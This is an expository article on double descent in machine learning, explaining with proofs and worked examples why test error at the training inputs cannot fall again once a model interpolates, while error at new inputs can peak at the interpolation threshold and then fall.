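# Double descent in test error: when it can appear, when it cannot, and how fixed-design evaluation hides it

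## What does double descent mean, and which error does it describe?

Double descent is a pattern in the test error of statistical and machine learning models. As a model becomes more flexible, its error on test data first falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak usually occurs where the model is just flexible enough to fit its training data exactly. Textbook statistics explains the first fall and the rise. The second fall surprised many researchers because it means a model far too flexible by textbook standards can predict better than one of moderate size.

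"Test error" can mean the error on new labels collected at the training inputs, or the error at new inputs. Much of classical regression theory was developed for the first kind of test, while machine learning today almost always uses the second. The same model can have very different error curves under the two.

### Noisy data and the U-shaped curve

Supervised learning starts from n training examples, each an input x paired with a label y. The input might be the floor area and age of a house, and the label its price. The standard set-up for the data is

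yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ,  for i = 1, …, n,

where f is an unknown function giving the true mean label at each input and ε is random noise with mean zero. The noise variance, σ², measures how widely labels scatter around f(x) when the input stays the same: two houses of equal area and age still sell for different prices. A learning method takes the n examples and returns a predictor f̂, which is an estimate of f.

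Squared loss, (y − f̂(x))², scores a single prediction. Its average over the training examples is the training error:

training error = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))².

Low training error is easy to get because a flexible enough predictor can fit every training label exactly, including the noise. This is called interpolation. Capacity is a model's flexibility, usually measured by the number of fitted parameters, p.

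Capacity affects predictions through bias and variance. Imagine collecting many training sets of the same size and fitting the same kind of model to each. At any given input x the predictions will differ from one training set to the next. Their variance is their spread around their own average, and their bias is the distance from that average to the truth, f(x). Under squared loss, the expected error on a fresh label at x splits exactly into

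σ² + bias² + variance.

No predictor can remove the σ² term, which comes from the noise in the fresh label. The bias and variance terms depend on the model. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias, which more data will not remove. A high-degree polynomial has little bias, but it can have high variance because its shape can change drastically when the noise in the training labels changes.

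The classical expectation is that test error plotted against model capacity forms a U. When capacity is low, the model is too rigid and bias dominates. As capacity grows, variance comes to dominate and the model overfits, meaning that it adapts to accidents of its training data at the expense of prediction. Test error is lowest at an intermediate capacity. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote a standard textbook's conclusion from this curve, that a predictor fitting its training set perfectly has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly".

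Neural networks seem to contradict that advice. Practitioners routinely train them until the training error is at or near zero, and the networks often predict well anyway. Low training error doesn't show that the data were clean, either. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in which state-of-the-art networks could interpolate their training data even after the experimenters had replaced the labels with random ones.

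### Least squares on both sides of p = n

Neural networks are hard to analyse, and most of the exact results on double descent concern linear regression. A linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of p features of the input, and least squares finds the weights (the coefficients) that minimise the training error. A feature can be any fixed function of the raw input, such as x² or x³, so a linear regression can fit curves.

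Fitting n labels exactly with p coefficients means solving n equations in p unknowns. With fewer coefficients than examples, there is in general no exact solution, and least squares gives the closest fit. At p = n there is exactly one solution, provided the inputs are distinct and no feature is a linear combination of the others. This is the interpolation threshold, the smallest capacity at which the model interpolates. The threshold can differ for other models. A network that sorts inputs into K classes must fit K outputs per example, and Belkin and colleagues observed the threshold of their small networks at about n × K parameters.

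When p > n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, so minimizing training error no longer determines a single solution. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit whose coefficient vector has the smallest Euclidean length. For example, if the only training example has label 2 and two features that both equal 1, any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit it exactly, including (2, 0) and (3, −1). The minimum-norm solution is (1, 1), with length √2.

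In matrix form, let X be the table with one row per training example and one column per feature. Least squares then gives the coefficients

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy when p ≤ n,

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y when p > n,

and the formula for p > n is the minimum-norm solution. To check that it interpolates, multiply it by X: the product XXᵀ cancels against its inverse and leaves y. Nobody has to ask for the shortest solution explicitly. As Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, points out, ordinary gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction behind most neural network training) ends up there by itself if all coefficients start at zero.

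### The second descent

In a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Belkin and colleagues found that as capacity grew past the interpolation threshold, test error peaked at the threshold and then fell again, often below the bottom of the U-shaped curve. They named the whole shape double descent. Their evidence came from neural networks, random-feature regressions and ensembles of decision trees. Others had seen similar curves in particular models, but this paper proposed that the pattern was general.

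Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, gives a small example of the shape. He samples the function tanh(10x), a smooth step, at 51 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and fits polynomials of every degree from 0 to 100 by least squares. He measures the error as the largest gap between polynomial and function anywhere in the interval. The error falls at first as the degree rises. Then the polynomials begin to swing wildly between the sample points near the ends of the interval, and at degree 50 the error exceeds ten million. A polynomial of degree 50 has 51 coefficients, one per sample point, so p = n here. The error falls again from degree 50 to about 58.

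In Trefethen's example, the error that falls after the peak is the error between the sample points. From degree 50 onward, there are polynomials that pass through all 51 points, and the method chooses among them. The example has no noise, and the later fits are not especially good. Trefethen says that better-targeted methods would beat them on a problem this simple.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of curve by what is on the horizontal axis. Model-wise double descent plots test error against model size, with every model trained to completion. Epoch-wise double descent follows a single large model through training, where one epoch is one pass over the training data. Sample-wise double descent keeps the model and training procedure fixed and adds training examples, which can increase test error as the number of examples approaches the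 largest number the model can fit. In Nakkiran's linear regression with 1,000 features, test error first falls as examples are added, then rises to a peak at 1,000 examples, and falls from then on. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes double descent as a behaviour of test error over either capacity or training time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that double descent is consistent with the split of error into noise, bias and variance. The split is an algebraic identity, so it holds for models of any size. Double descent contradicts the further assumption that variance must keep growing with capacity, which is easy to mistake for part of the identity.

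### Three ways to score one fit

An example with three data points shows how much the measured error depends on the test. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so σ² = 1. If the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2 and the noise is +1, −1 and +1, the training labels are 1, 0 and 3.

Three predictors can be fitted to these data. Least squares gives the straight line x + 1/3. The parabola 2x² − 3x + 1 has three coefficients for three labels and interpolates them. A join-the-dots predictor, which connects neighbouring points with straight segments and stays flat beyond the last one, also interpolates them.

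The line misses the old labels at the old inputs by 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3, so its training error is 0.89. Both interpolating predictors have zero training error.

If we collect fresh labels at the same inputs and the noise this time is −1, +1, +1, the labels are −1, 2 and 3. The parabola still predicts 1, 0 and 3, so its squared errors are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67. This average varies with the draw of labels, but its expected value is 2, because each fresh label is equally likely to match the old one, giving a squared error of 0, or differ from it by 2, giving a squared error of 4. Join-the-dots makes the same predictions at these three inputs, so its expected error is also 2. The line is 1/3 above the truth everywhere, so its expected error is 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11.

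The final test uses the new inputs 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, again with fresh labels. The true means there are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The parabola predicts 0, 1 and 6, and its expected error is 5.25, mostly because of the large miss at 2.5. Join-the-dots predicts 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and its expected error is 1.08.

| Predictor | Old inputs, old labels | Old inputs, fresh labels | New inputs, fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
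| Straight line | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Parabola | 0 | 2 | 5.25 |
| Join-the-dots | 0 | 2 | 1.08 |

The noise in this example favors join-the-dots because it alternates in sign and so cancels halfway between the points. But the contrast with the parabola remains when we average over all eight possible patterns of training noise. Join-the-dots then scores 1.75 at the new inputs and the parabola scores 3.22, while both still score exactly 2 at the old inputs.

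The middle column of the table is the in-sample error and the right-hand column stands for the out-of-sample error. In general, with ỹᵢ for a fresh label at the old input xᵢ,

in-sample error = E[ (1/n) Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² ],

and with (x₀, y₀) for a new input and label from the distribution that produced the training data,

out-of-sample error = E[ (y₀ − f̂(x₀))² ].

The symbol E stands for an average over everything random, which normally includes the training labels that went into f̂. (The table holds one set of training labels constant to keep the arithmetic short, and three new inputs do duty for a whole distribution.)

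In-sample error is easy to confuse with training error because both use the training inputs, but in-sample error is measured on fresh labels. The fitted predictor has adapted to the old labels and their noise, not to the fresh ones. For least squares with p ≤ n, *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) shows that in-sample error exceeds training error by exactly 2σ²p/n on average. For the straight line above, with p = 2 and n = 3, this gap is 4/3, which matches the average in-sample error of 5/3 and training error of 1/3 over the eight noise patterns. Each added coefficient widens the gap, so as training error approaches zero, it becomes a worse guide to in-sample error.

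### What "fixed design" runs together

Statisticians associate in-sample error with the fixed design, a setting that treats the training inputs as given and scores predictions at those same inputs. The word "design" comes from experiments in which somebody chooses the inputs: a chemist who measures the yield of a reaction at 20, 40 and 60 degrees has designed them. Rosset and Tibshirani call this perhaps the predominant view of regression, and they point out that it combines two assumptions:

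- (i) The training inputs are not random. All the randomness in training comes from the labels.
- (ii) The test inputs equal the training inputs, and the test labels are independent fresh draws at those inputs.

Either assumption can hold without the other. If the chemist's employer later runs the reaction at 35 degrees, (i) still holds but (ii) does not. If a polling firm picks households at random and returns to the same ones a month later, (i) fails because the inputs were random, but (ii) holds because the test repeats them.

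Rosset and Tibshirani define three settings. Fixed-X makes both assumptions, and its prediction error is averaged over the training labels and new test labels, with the inputs held fixed. Same-X drops (i) and keeps (ii), so the training inputs are a random sample and the predictor is tested at those same inputs. Its error is the Fixed-X error averaged over random input samples. Random-X drops both assumptions and tests the predictor at a newly drawn input. Same-X error is what most people mean by in-sample error, and Random-X error is out-of-sample error. In all three settings, the noise has the same variance at every input.

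They regard (ii) as the critical assumption, the one that most realistic prediction problems violate. It is also the one that matters for double descent. Whether the training inputs were chosen or drawn at random does not affect whether in-sample error falls past the threshold, because if it never falls for any particular set of inputs, averaging over many sets cannot make it fall. Test error can fall there when the test uses new inputs. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, therefore uses "fixed design" for any setting in which the test repeats the training inputs, random or not, and "random design" for one in which training and test inputs are separate draws from one distribution.

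Error can be lower at new inputs than at the old ones, though not for ordinary least squares with p ≤ n, where Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the Random-X error is never below the Same-X error. They also show that for ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large coefficients, the variance part of the error can be smaller at new inputs when the penalty is heavy. Join-the-dots has an error of 1.75 at new inputs and 2 at the old ones. At an old input it repeats a single noisy label, but halfway between two inputs it averages two labels, which halves the noise variance.

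In much everyday statistics, it hardly matters which error is measured. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, note that the two errors should behave alike when the functions are smooth and n is large compared with p. They can diverge badly when there are many features or the predictors are not smooth. This applies to least squares past its interpolation threshold, where there are more features than examples. When Patil and colleagues fit least squares to 100 training examples with 1 to 300 features, using the minimum-norm solution past 100 features, the out-of-sample error shows double descent.

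Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) note in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that in-sample error, which is measured at the training inputs, cannot have a second descent once a model interpolates. Error at new inputs can fall again. Curth adds that the published double descent curves all come from random designs. The two errors can be measured with the same model and training data, and differ only in the inputs used for testing.

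## Why can error at the training inputs not fall again once a model fits the data exactly?

An interpolating model predicts the training label at every training input, whatever it predicts elsewhere. Testing it at the same inputs therefore only compares the training labels with fresh ones, so every interpolating model has the same error. Curth and colleagues use this to prove that in-sample error cannot have a second descent.

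### The proof

The proof works for any loss function L(ỹ, ŷ) that scores a prediction ŷ against a label ỹ, such as squared loss.

1. In a fixed design, the test examples are the old inputs with fresh labels, (x₁, ỹ₁), …, (xₙ, ỹₙ).
2. The test loss of a predictor f̂ is (1/n) Σᵢ L(ỹᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)).
3. If f̂ interpolates, then f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, where yᵢ is the old label.
4. Substituting yᵢ for f̂(xᵢ) turns the test loss into (1/n) Σᵢ L(ỹᵢ, yᵢ).

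The last expression depends only on the two sets of labels, not on f̂ or p. Any two interpolating models therefore have the same loss on every draw of fresh labels, and so the same expected loss. Adding parameters past the interpolation threshold replaces one interpolating model with another, so the in-sample error does not change.

The argument applies to any kind of model, including neural networks, decision trees and polynomials. Two models that fit the training labels exactly have the same in-sample error, however else they differ, even if one is a network and the other a tree. Further epochs of training cannot change a network's in-sample error as long as it keeps fitting every training label exactly. Averaging the predictions of several exact fits gives another exact fit, so an ensemble of a thousand interpolating trees has the same in-sample error as a single one. As Curth and colleagues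 put it, a more complex model could do better on this test only by giving up its perfect performance on the training set. The argument does require the fit to be exact and the fresh labels to come from the same source as before.

The height of the flat line depends on the loss function. Suppose there are two classes, each label is independently wrong with probability 0.1, and the loss counts mistakes. An interpolating classifier then errs whenever the old and fresh labels disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A classifier that always predicted the correct class would err with probability 0.1.

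### Twice the noise variance

Under squared loss the height is 2σ². The old label is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ and the fresh one is ỹᵢ = f(xᵢ) + ε̃ᵢ, with the same true mean f(xᵢ) in both. Subtracting one from the other cancels the true mean and leaves only noise:

E[(ỹᵢ − yᵢ)²] = E[(ε̃ᵢ − εᵢ)²] = σ² + σ² − 2E[ε̃ᵢεᵢ] = 2σ².

The final term vanishes because the two noise terms are independent and have mean zero. The complexity of f makes no difference, since f has cancelled.

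Curth reaches the same number through bias and variance. Over many training sets with the same inputs, the label at xᵢ averages to f(xᵢ). An interpolating model's prediction at xᵢ equals the training label, so its bias is 0 and its variance is σ². Noise in the fresh label adds another σ², for a total of 2σ². In the three-point example σ² was 1, so both interpolating predictors had an error of 2 at the training inputs.

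The true function f would have an error of σ² on this test, so interpolation adds exactly σ². Patil and colleagues point out that this excess stays at σ² however large n becomes. This is because each new training input has its own noisy label, which the model also reproduces.

How much an extra σ² matters depends on how noisy the labels are. Another of Curth's simulations uses k-nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the k training examples closest to an input. With k = 1 the method interpolates, because the closest example to a training input is that input itself. Larger values of k reduce the variance to σ²/k but usually add bias, because the neighbours have different true means. With noisy labels, in-sample error followed the classical U shape and was lowest at an intermediate k. When Curth set the noise to zero, k = 1 gave the lowest in-sample error, because repeating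 a noiseless label predicts perfectly.

### n effective parameters

One classical measure of a model's complexity is its effective number of parameters, which describes how strongly its predictions depend on individual training labels. At the training inputs, this number stops growing at the threshold, exactly where the error stops growing, even though larger models have more parameters.

The measure is simplest for a linear smoother, a predictor whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels,

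f̂(x) = Σⱼ sⱼ(x) yⱼ,

with weights sⱼ(x) that do not depend on the labels. Least squares has this form on both sides of p = n, and so does join-the-dots. Noise of variance σ² in each label gives the prediction at xᵢ a variance of σ² Σⱼ sⱼ(xᵢ)². Summing over the training inputs and dividing by σ² gives the effective number of parameters:

pₑ = Σᵢ Σⱼ sⱼ(xᵢ)².

For ordinary least squares with p ≤ n, this equals p, which is the reason for the scaling.

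Curth and colleagues prove that every interpolating linear smoother has pₑ = n. The weights do not depend on the labels, so the same weights must reproduce any possible labels. Suppose the j-th label is 1 and all others are 0. The prediction at xᵢ is sⱼ(xᵢ), and interpolation requires it to be 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. At each training input, the smoother therefore puts a weight of 1 on that input's own label and 0 on all others. There are n weights equal to 1, so the squared weights add up to n.

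A predictor that uses the labels to choose its weights can fit the data exactly with pₑ below n. A regression tree, for example, sorts the training examples into groups and predicts each group's average label. If a group holds two examples with the same label, the average reproduces both with weights of ½ and ½, so each input contributes ½ to pₑ instead of 1. The in-sample error is still 2σ² for any method that always interpolates, because its predictions at the training inputs equal the training labels.

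An older definition avoids the exception. It adds up the covariances between labels and predictions at the training inputs:

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)).

When a model interpolates, its prediction at each training input equals the label, so each covariance is σ² and the degrees of freedom (df) equal n. Patil and colleagues note that this holds whether or not the predictor is linear. In their least squares example, the degrees of freedom rise linearly to n = 100 and then stay there.

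The value 2σ² also follows from the same definition in another way. In-sample error equals expected training error plus 2σ²·df/n, by a theorem of the statistician Bradley Efron. An interpolating model has zero training error and n degrees of freedom, so its in-sample error is 2σ².

The tie is a practical problem for anyone choosing between models. Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021) observed in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* that three standard selection criteria, Mallows's Cp, AIC and BIC, cannot distinguish between interpolating least squares models. Each criterion balances training error against complexity, and these models have the same value for both. In the paper's example, with 20 training examples and up to 100 features, the classical degrees of freedom are constant past 20 features, although the models differ widely in how well they predict at new inputs.

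### Least squares below the threshold

The impossibility proof covers only models that interpolate, so it does not show whether in-sample error peaks as models approach the interpolation threshold, the way error at new inputs does. For least squares, the exact formula for in-sample error when p < n rules out a peak caused by diverging variance.

Write y for the list of n training labels, **f** for the list of true means at the training inputs and ε for the list of noise terms, so that y = **f** + ε. Least squares replaces y with the closest list of predictions that the features can produce. This is Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ is a projection matrix. Splitting the labels into their two parts gives

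Hy = H**f** + Hε.

The first part does not depend on the noise, so it is the average prediction. Its distance from the truth, **f** − H**f**, is the bias: whatever the p features cannot reproduce of the true function at these inputs. The second part is the noise that the fit has absorbed. Its variances at the n training inputs add up to σ² times the trace of HHᵀ (the sum of its diagonal entries). For a projection, HHᵀ = H, and the trace of H is p. Dividing by n gives

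in-sample error = σ² + (1/n)‖**f** − H**f**‖² + σ²p/n.

The factor p/n comes from projecting the noise, a vector in n dimensions, onto p of those dimensions. The noise has the same expected squared length, σ², in every direction, so the projection keeps p/n of its total squared length on average.

Kakade proves the variance part of this formula in a few lines in the lecture notes *Fixed Design and Least Squares*. Rosset and Tibshirani derive it while comparing error at the training inputs with error at new ones. If the features can reproduce the true function exactly, the bias term is zero and the formula simplifies to σ²(1 + p/n), as course notes from the University of Toronto present it.

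Each added feature raises the variance term by σ²/n, whatever the values in X, as long as no feature is a linear combination of the others. It also lowers the bias term or leaves it unchanged. Under this bias-variance trade-off, a new feature lowers the in-sample error if it removes more than σ²/n of squared bias and raises it if it removes less.

At p = n the features can reproduce any list of n labels, so the bias is zero and the variance term has reached σ². The total error is 2σ², and the curve meets the flat line without a jump. The variance never exceeds σ² on either side of the threshold. In any single data set, the absorbed noise Hε cannot be longer than ε, because a projection never lengthens a vector. The coefficients may be enormous near p = n, but their effects cancel at the training inputs. Trefethen's polynomial of degree 50 shows that this cancellation is limited to those inputs.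 It swings wildly between the sample points, yet in exact arithmetic it passes through every one of them.

Fixed-design scoring thus hides the peak as well as the second descent. A statistician who scored least squares this way would see a modest penalty for using too many features, then no change as more were added, and would have little reason to explore further. Kakade's notes cover the case of more features than examples in one sentence, describing the risk of least squares there as "not useful" because the predictions equal the labels. They then discuss the two usual remedies, shrinking the coefficients and selecting fewer features.

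The formula also covers sample-wise curves, where the model stays the same and the number of examples, n, grows. If a regression has 1,000 features, as in Nakkiran's experiment, and they can reproduce the true function, more data never increases its error at the training inputs. That error is 2σ² for every n up to 1,000 and σ²(1 + 1,000/n) beyond that, so it falls to 1.5σ² at 2,000 examples.

### A curve for 100 training examples

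Curth plots in-sample error and error at new inputs for the same fits in a simulation with n = 100 training examples and a growing number of features, p. The true function is the sum of the first 50 features divided by √50, and the noise variance is σ² = 0.25. In-sample error follows a U up to p = 100 and is constant from there on, so only the error at new inputs shows double descent.

The simulation adapts one from *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020). They first drew 200 labels, then built 20 informative features by adding random noise to the labels, and added further features of pure noise. Curth instead generated the labels from the features, which fixes σ² directly and makes it easy to draw a new label at a training input.

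We can also work out the in-sample curve by hand. This calculation is separate from Curth's simulation and adds the assumption that the features are independent standard normal variables. The true function then has a variance of 1 across inputs.

With p features, for p up to 50, the model can reproduce the part of the true function that uses those features. The omitted part has a variance of 1 − p/50. Some of that omitted part gets into the fit anyway. At 100 particular inputs, even unrelated features line up with it slightly by chance, and p of them capture p/100 of it on average. The squared bias is what remains, (1 − p/50)(1 − p/100). Averaged over random draws of the training inputs,

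in-sample error = 0.25 + (1 − p/50)(1 − p/100) + 0.25p/100, for p ≤ 50.

From p = 50 to p = 100, the bias is zero and the in-sample error is 0.25 + 0.25p/100. From p = 100 on, the in-sample error is 2σ² = 0.5. Up to p = 100, the training error in the table is the in-sample error minus Rosset and Tibshirani's gap of 2σ²p/n. After that, the training error is zero.

| Features p | Squared bias | Variance | In-sample error | Training error |
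|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The lowest error, 0.375, comes at p = 50, where the model has every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. The next 50 features fit only noise and together raise the error by 0.125, which is the most that overfitting can add on this test. Leaving out too many relevant features can add more. A model with 37 or fewer features has a higher in-sample error than any interpolating model.

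The U shape in this example depends on the order of the features. If the 50 irrelevant features came first and the 50 relevant ones second, the same calculation would give errors of 1.25 at p = 0, 0.875 at p = 50 and 0.56 at p = 75. The curve would reach its minimum of 0.49 near p = 94 and end at 0.5. The irrelevant features lower the error here because their chance alignment with the true function still holds when the test repeats the same inputs, though it doesn't hold at new inputs.

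## Why does error at new inputs peak and then fall?

When p is close to n, the training inputs hardly vary along some directions in feature space. Least squares estimates a slope along each of these directions, and a little label noise can make the slopes enormous. The resulting errors are small at the training inputs but not at new ones, so only the error at new inputs peaks. When p is well above n, the nearly flat directions are gone and noise adds less error. Another source of error grows, however, because the training inputs cover a shrinking share of the feature space.

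### How least squares amplifies noise

Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, and two training examples have the feature values (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The noise is +1 and −1, so the labels are 1 and −1. The second feature differs by 0.2 between the examples while the labels differ by 2, so the only exact linear fit has coefficients 0 and 10. At the training inputs, this fit differs from the true function by 1, the size of the noise. At a new input with feature values (1, 1), it predicts 10 instead of 0.

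The general rule comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits the data matrix X into perpendicular directions:

X = Σₖ sₖ uₖvₖᵀ.

Each vₖ is a direction in feature space, and the singular value sₖ measures how far the training inputs spread along it. Training input xᵢ has a component of sₖuᵢₖ in that direction, where uᵢₖ is the i-th entry of uₖ. Both uₖ and vₖ have length 1, so the squared components of all the training inputs add up to sₖ². On both sides of p = n, the least squares coefficients are

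β̂ = Σₖ (uₖᵀy / sₖ) vₖ.

The labels y contain the noise ε, so least squares divides the noise by sₖ too. Each uₖᵀε has variance σ², which gives the prediction at an input x a variance of

σ² Σₖ (xᵀvₖ)² / sₖ².

Training inputs have small components along the directions in which the slopes are unreliable. At a training input, xᵢᵀvₖ equals sₖuᵢₖ, so sₖ cancels and the variance is σ² Σₖ uᵢₖ². Averaged over the training inputs, this is σ²p/n up to the threshold and σ² beyond it, the same in-sample variance as before.

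A new input's component along vₖ does not depend on sₖ, so it can be of ordinary size in a direction where the training inputs, by chance, had almost none. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (x₀ᵀvₖ)² over new inputs x₀ is 1 in every direction, so the average variance is σ² Σₖ 1/sₖ². *From Approximation to Emergence* traces the spike to this sum, which a single tiny singular value can dominate. In the example with two training inputs, the singular values are 1.41 and 0.14, and all the noise lies along the direction with the smaller one.

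For independent standard normal features, the smallest singular value is roughly the difference between √n and √p when both n and p are large. This follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. With n = 100, the smallest singular value is about 5 at p = 25, 0.5 at p = 90 and p = 110, and 4.1 at p = 200. A direction multiplies the noise variance by 0.04 if its singular value is 5, and by 4 if its singular value is 0.5.

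The smallest singular value of X is lowest at p = n even if the features are not normally distributed. When p ≤ n, it is the shortest length that Xb can have when b is a coefficient vector of length 1. An extra feature gives more vectors b to choose from, so it cannot raise this minimum. When p ≥ n, the smallest singular value is the shortest length of Xᵀa, where a has length 1 and one entry per training example. An extra feature adds an entry to Xᵀa, which cannot shorten it, so the minimum cannot fall.

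*Double Descent Demystified* (2023) explains the same low point in the smallest singular value by considering what happens as examples, rather than features, are added. The first few examples usually point in different directions. Just before n reaches p, only one direction is left uncovered, and the next example is unlikely to have a large component along it, so it adds a small singular value. The paper also fits linear regressions to three real data sets (life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes). In all three, test error spikes at the threshold, and the smallest singular value is lowest near it.

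The peak can appear without label noise. *Double Descent Demystified* points out that least squares amplifies anything in the labels that the best model of the given size cannot reproduce. Trefethen's labels had no noise, but a polynomial of moderate degree cannot match tanh(10x) exactly.

### Excess bias and excess variance

Rosset and Tibshirani split the gap between the two kinds of test error into two parts:

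out-of-sample error = in-sample error + B⁺ + V⁺.

The excess bias, B⁺, is the average squared bias at new inputs minus the average squared bias at the training inputs. The excess variance, V⁺, is the same difference for the variance. For least squares with p ≤ n, both are provably nonnegative, whatever the true function and the input distribution.

When the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, V⁺ has an exact formula for p < n − 1. Rosset and Tibshirani get it from known facts about random matrices, but it also follows from a property of the chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables:

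1. For given training inputs, the prediction at x₀ has variance σ²x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀.
2. Rescaling the features or replacing them with uncorrelated combinations does not change the predictions, so we can take them to be independent standard normal variables. The average variance over new inputs is then σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹.
3. Each diagonal entry is 1 divided by a squared length. The length is that of what remains of one feature's column in X after a regression on the other p − 1 columns. The column has n independent normal entries and the regression removes p − 1 dimensions, so the squared length is a sum of n − p + 1 squared standard normals.
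4. The reciprocal of a sum of m such squares has mean 1/(m − 2). Each diagonal entry therefore averages 1/(n − p − 1), and the variance at new inputs averages σ²p/(n − p − 1).
5. Subtracting the in-sample variance, σ²p/n, leaves

V⁺ = (σ²p/n) · (p + 1)/(n − p − 1).

The ratio of excess variance to in-sample variance is (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). With 100 examples, it is 0.12 at p = 10, about 1 at p = 50 and 10 at p = 90. Testing at new inputs instead of the training inputs therefore makes little difference in a regression with few features, but a large one near the threshold.

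The mean in step 4 is infinite when m is 2 or less, which happens once p reaches n − 1. Any one data set still gives a finite error almost surely, but data sets in which one feature is nearly a combination of the others occur often enough to make the average infinite.

The formula for V⁺ can be accurate even when the inputs are not normal. Rosset and Tibshirani show that V⁺ approaches σ²γ²/(1 − γ) as n grows with p/n approaching γ < 1, for any inputs that are linear mixtures of independent, identically distributed variables. In their simulations with n = 100 and p = 50, the exact formula was also very accurate for correlated uniform inputs, which neither result covers. For heavy-tailed inputs, the true excess variance was considerably higher than the formula predicts. When the true function was not linear, the excess bias exceeded the in-sample bias, so in-sample error missed excess bias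 as well as excess variance.

Mallows's Cp, a classical selection criterion, can underestimate error at new inputs because it corrects the training error only for the in-sample gap of 2σ²p/n. With σ² = 0.25, n = 100, p = 90 and a correctly specified model, that correction is 0.45, while the formula gives a correction of 2.725 for new inputs.

### The fall past n

In the example with two training inputs, adding a third feature reduces the error at a new input, with the true function still zero. Let the new feature be 1 for the first example and −1 for the second. The minimum-norm solution now has coefficients of about 0, 0.10 and 0.99. It still fits both noisy labels exactly, but at the new input (1, 1, 1) it predicts 1.09 instead of 10. The third feature differs much more between the two examples than the second does, so fitting the labels no longer requires a large coefficient on the second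 feature. The singular value that was 0.14 is now 1.42.

More generally, extra features past n can never lengthen the minimum-norm solution. The old solution, with a coefficient of zero on the new feature, still fits the labels exactly, and there may be a shorter one that spreads the work over more features. Hastie and colleagues give the limiting length for independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. Let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients, which measures the strength of the signal. The expected squared length of β̂ approaches

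r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the squared length of the fitted coefficients is 3.25 at γ = 0.9 and 0.75 at γ = 2. The second value is less than the squared length of the true coefficients, which is 1, so the fit underestimates the signal there.

The underestimate is a bias. It arises because the minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it misses any part of the true coefficient vector that lies outside the n-dimensional space they span. When the features are independent standard normals, that space is oriented at random and captures, on average, a fraction n/p of the coefficient vector's squared length. The squared bias is therefore r²(1 − n/p), which is zero at the threshold and approaches r² as p grows and the model's predictions shrink toward zero.

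The second descent lasts as long as the variance falls faster than the bias rises. None of this affects in-sample error, because the training inputs have no components in the unseen directions.

### Exact error on both sides of the threshold

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the out-of-sample error for every n and p, with independent standard normal features and normal noise. Their formula covers models that use only some of the relevant features. Write a for the sum of the squared true coefficients on the features in the model, and b for the same sum over the features left out. The out-of-sample error is

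(b + σ²) · (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) when p ≤ n − 2,

infinite when n − 1 ≤ p ≤ n + 1,

a(1 − n/p) + (b + σ²) · (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) when p ≥ n + 2.

The omitted features appear next to σ² because their effect on the labels acts like noise when the model excludes them. Least squares amplifies both in the same way. For p ≤ n, the formula comes from work by Breiman and Freedman in 1983.

The proof for p > n splits the coefficient error into two perpendicular parts. The part outside the span of the training inputs gives the bias, a(1 − n/p). The part inside the span comes from the noise and the omitted features, and its size depends on the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each entry is again the reciprocal of a sum of squared normals, now with p − n + 1 terms, so its mean is 1/(p − n − 1). The variance formulas on the two sides of the threshold are the same except that n and p are exchanged.

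If n and p grow together and the model contains all the relevant features, the formula becomes simpler. Hastie and colleagues prove that the error then approaches

σ² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

σ² + r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

They omit the leading σ² because they measure distance from the true mean instead of from a noisy label. Their limit also holds for non-normal features, as long as these are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and tails that are not too heavy.

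Both versions also explain why more data can increase error. For a model with 200 features, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, going from 100 to 190 training examples raises the error from 1.00 to 5.58, because the model moves closer to its threshold. With 400 examples, the error falls to 0.50.

### The curve for 100 examples, at new inputs

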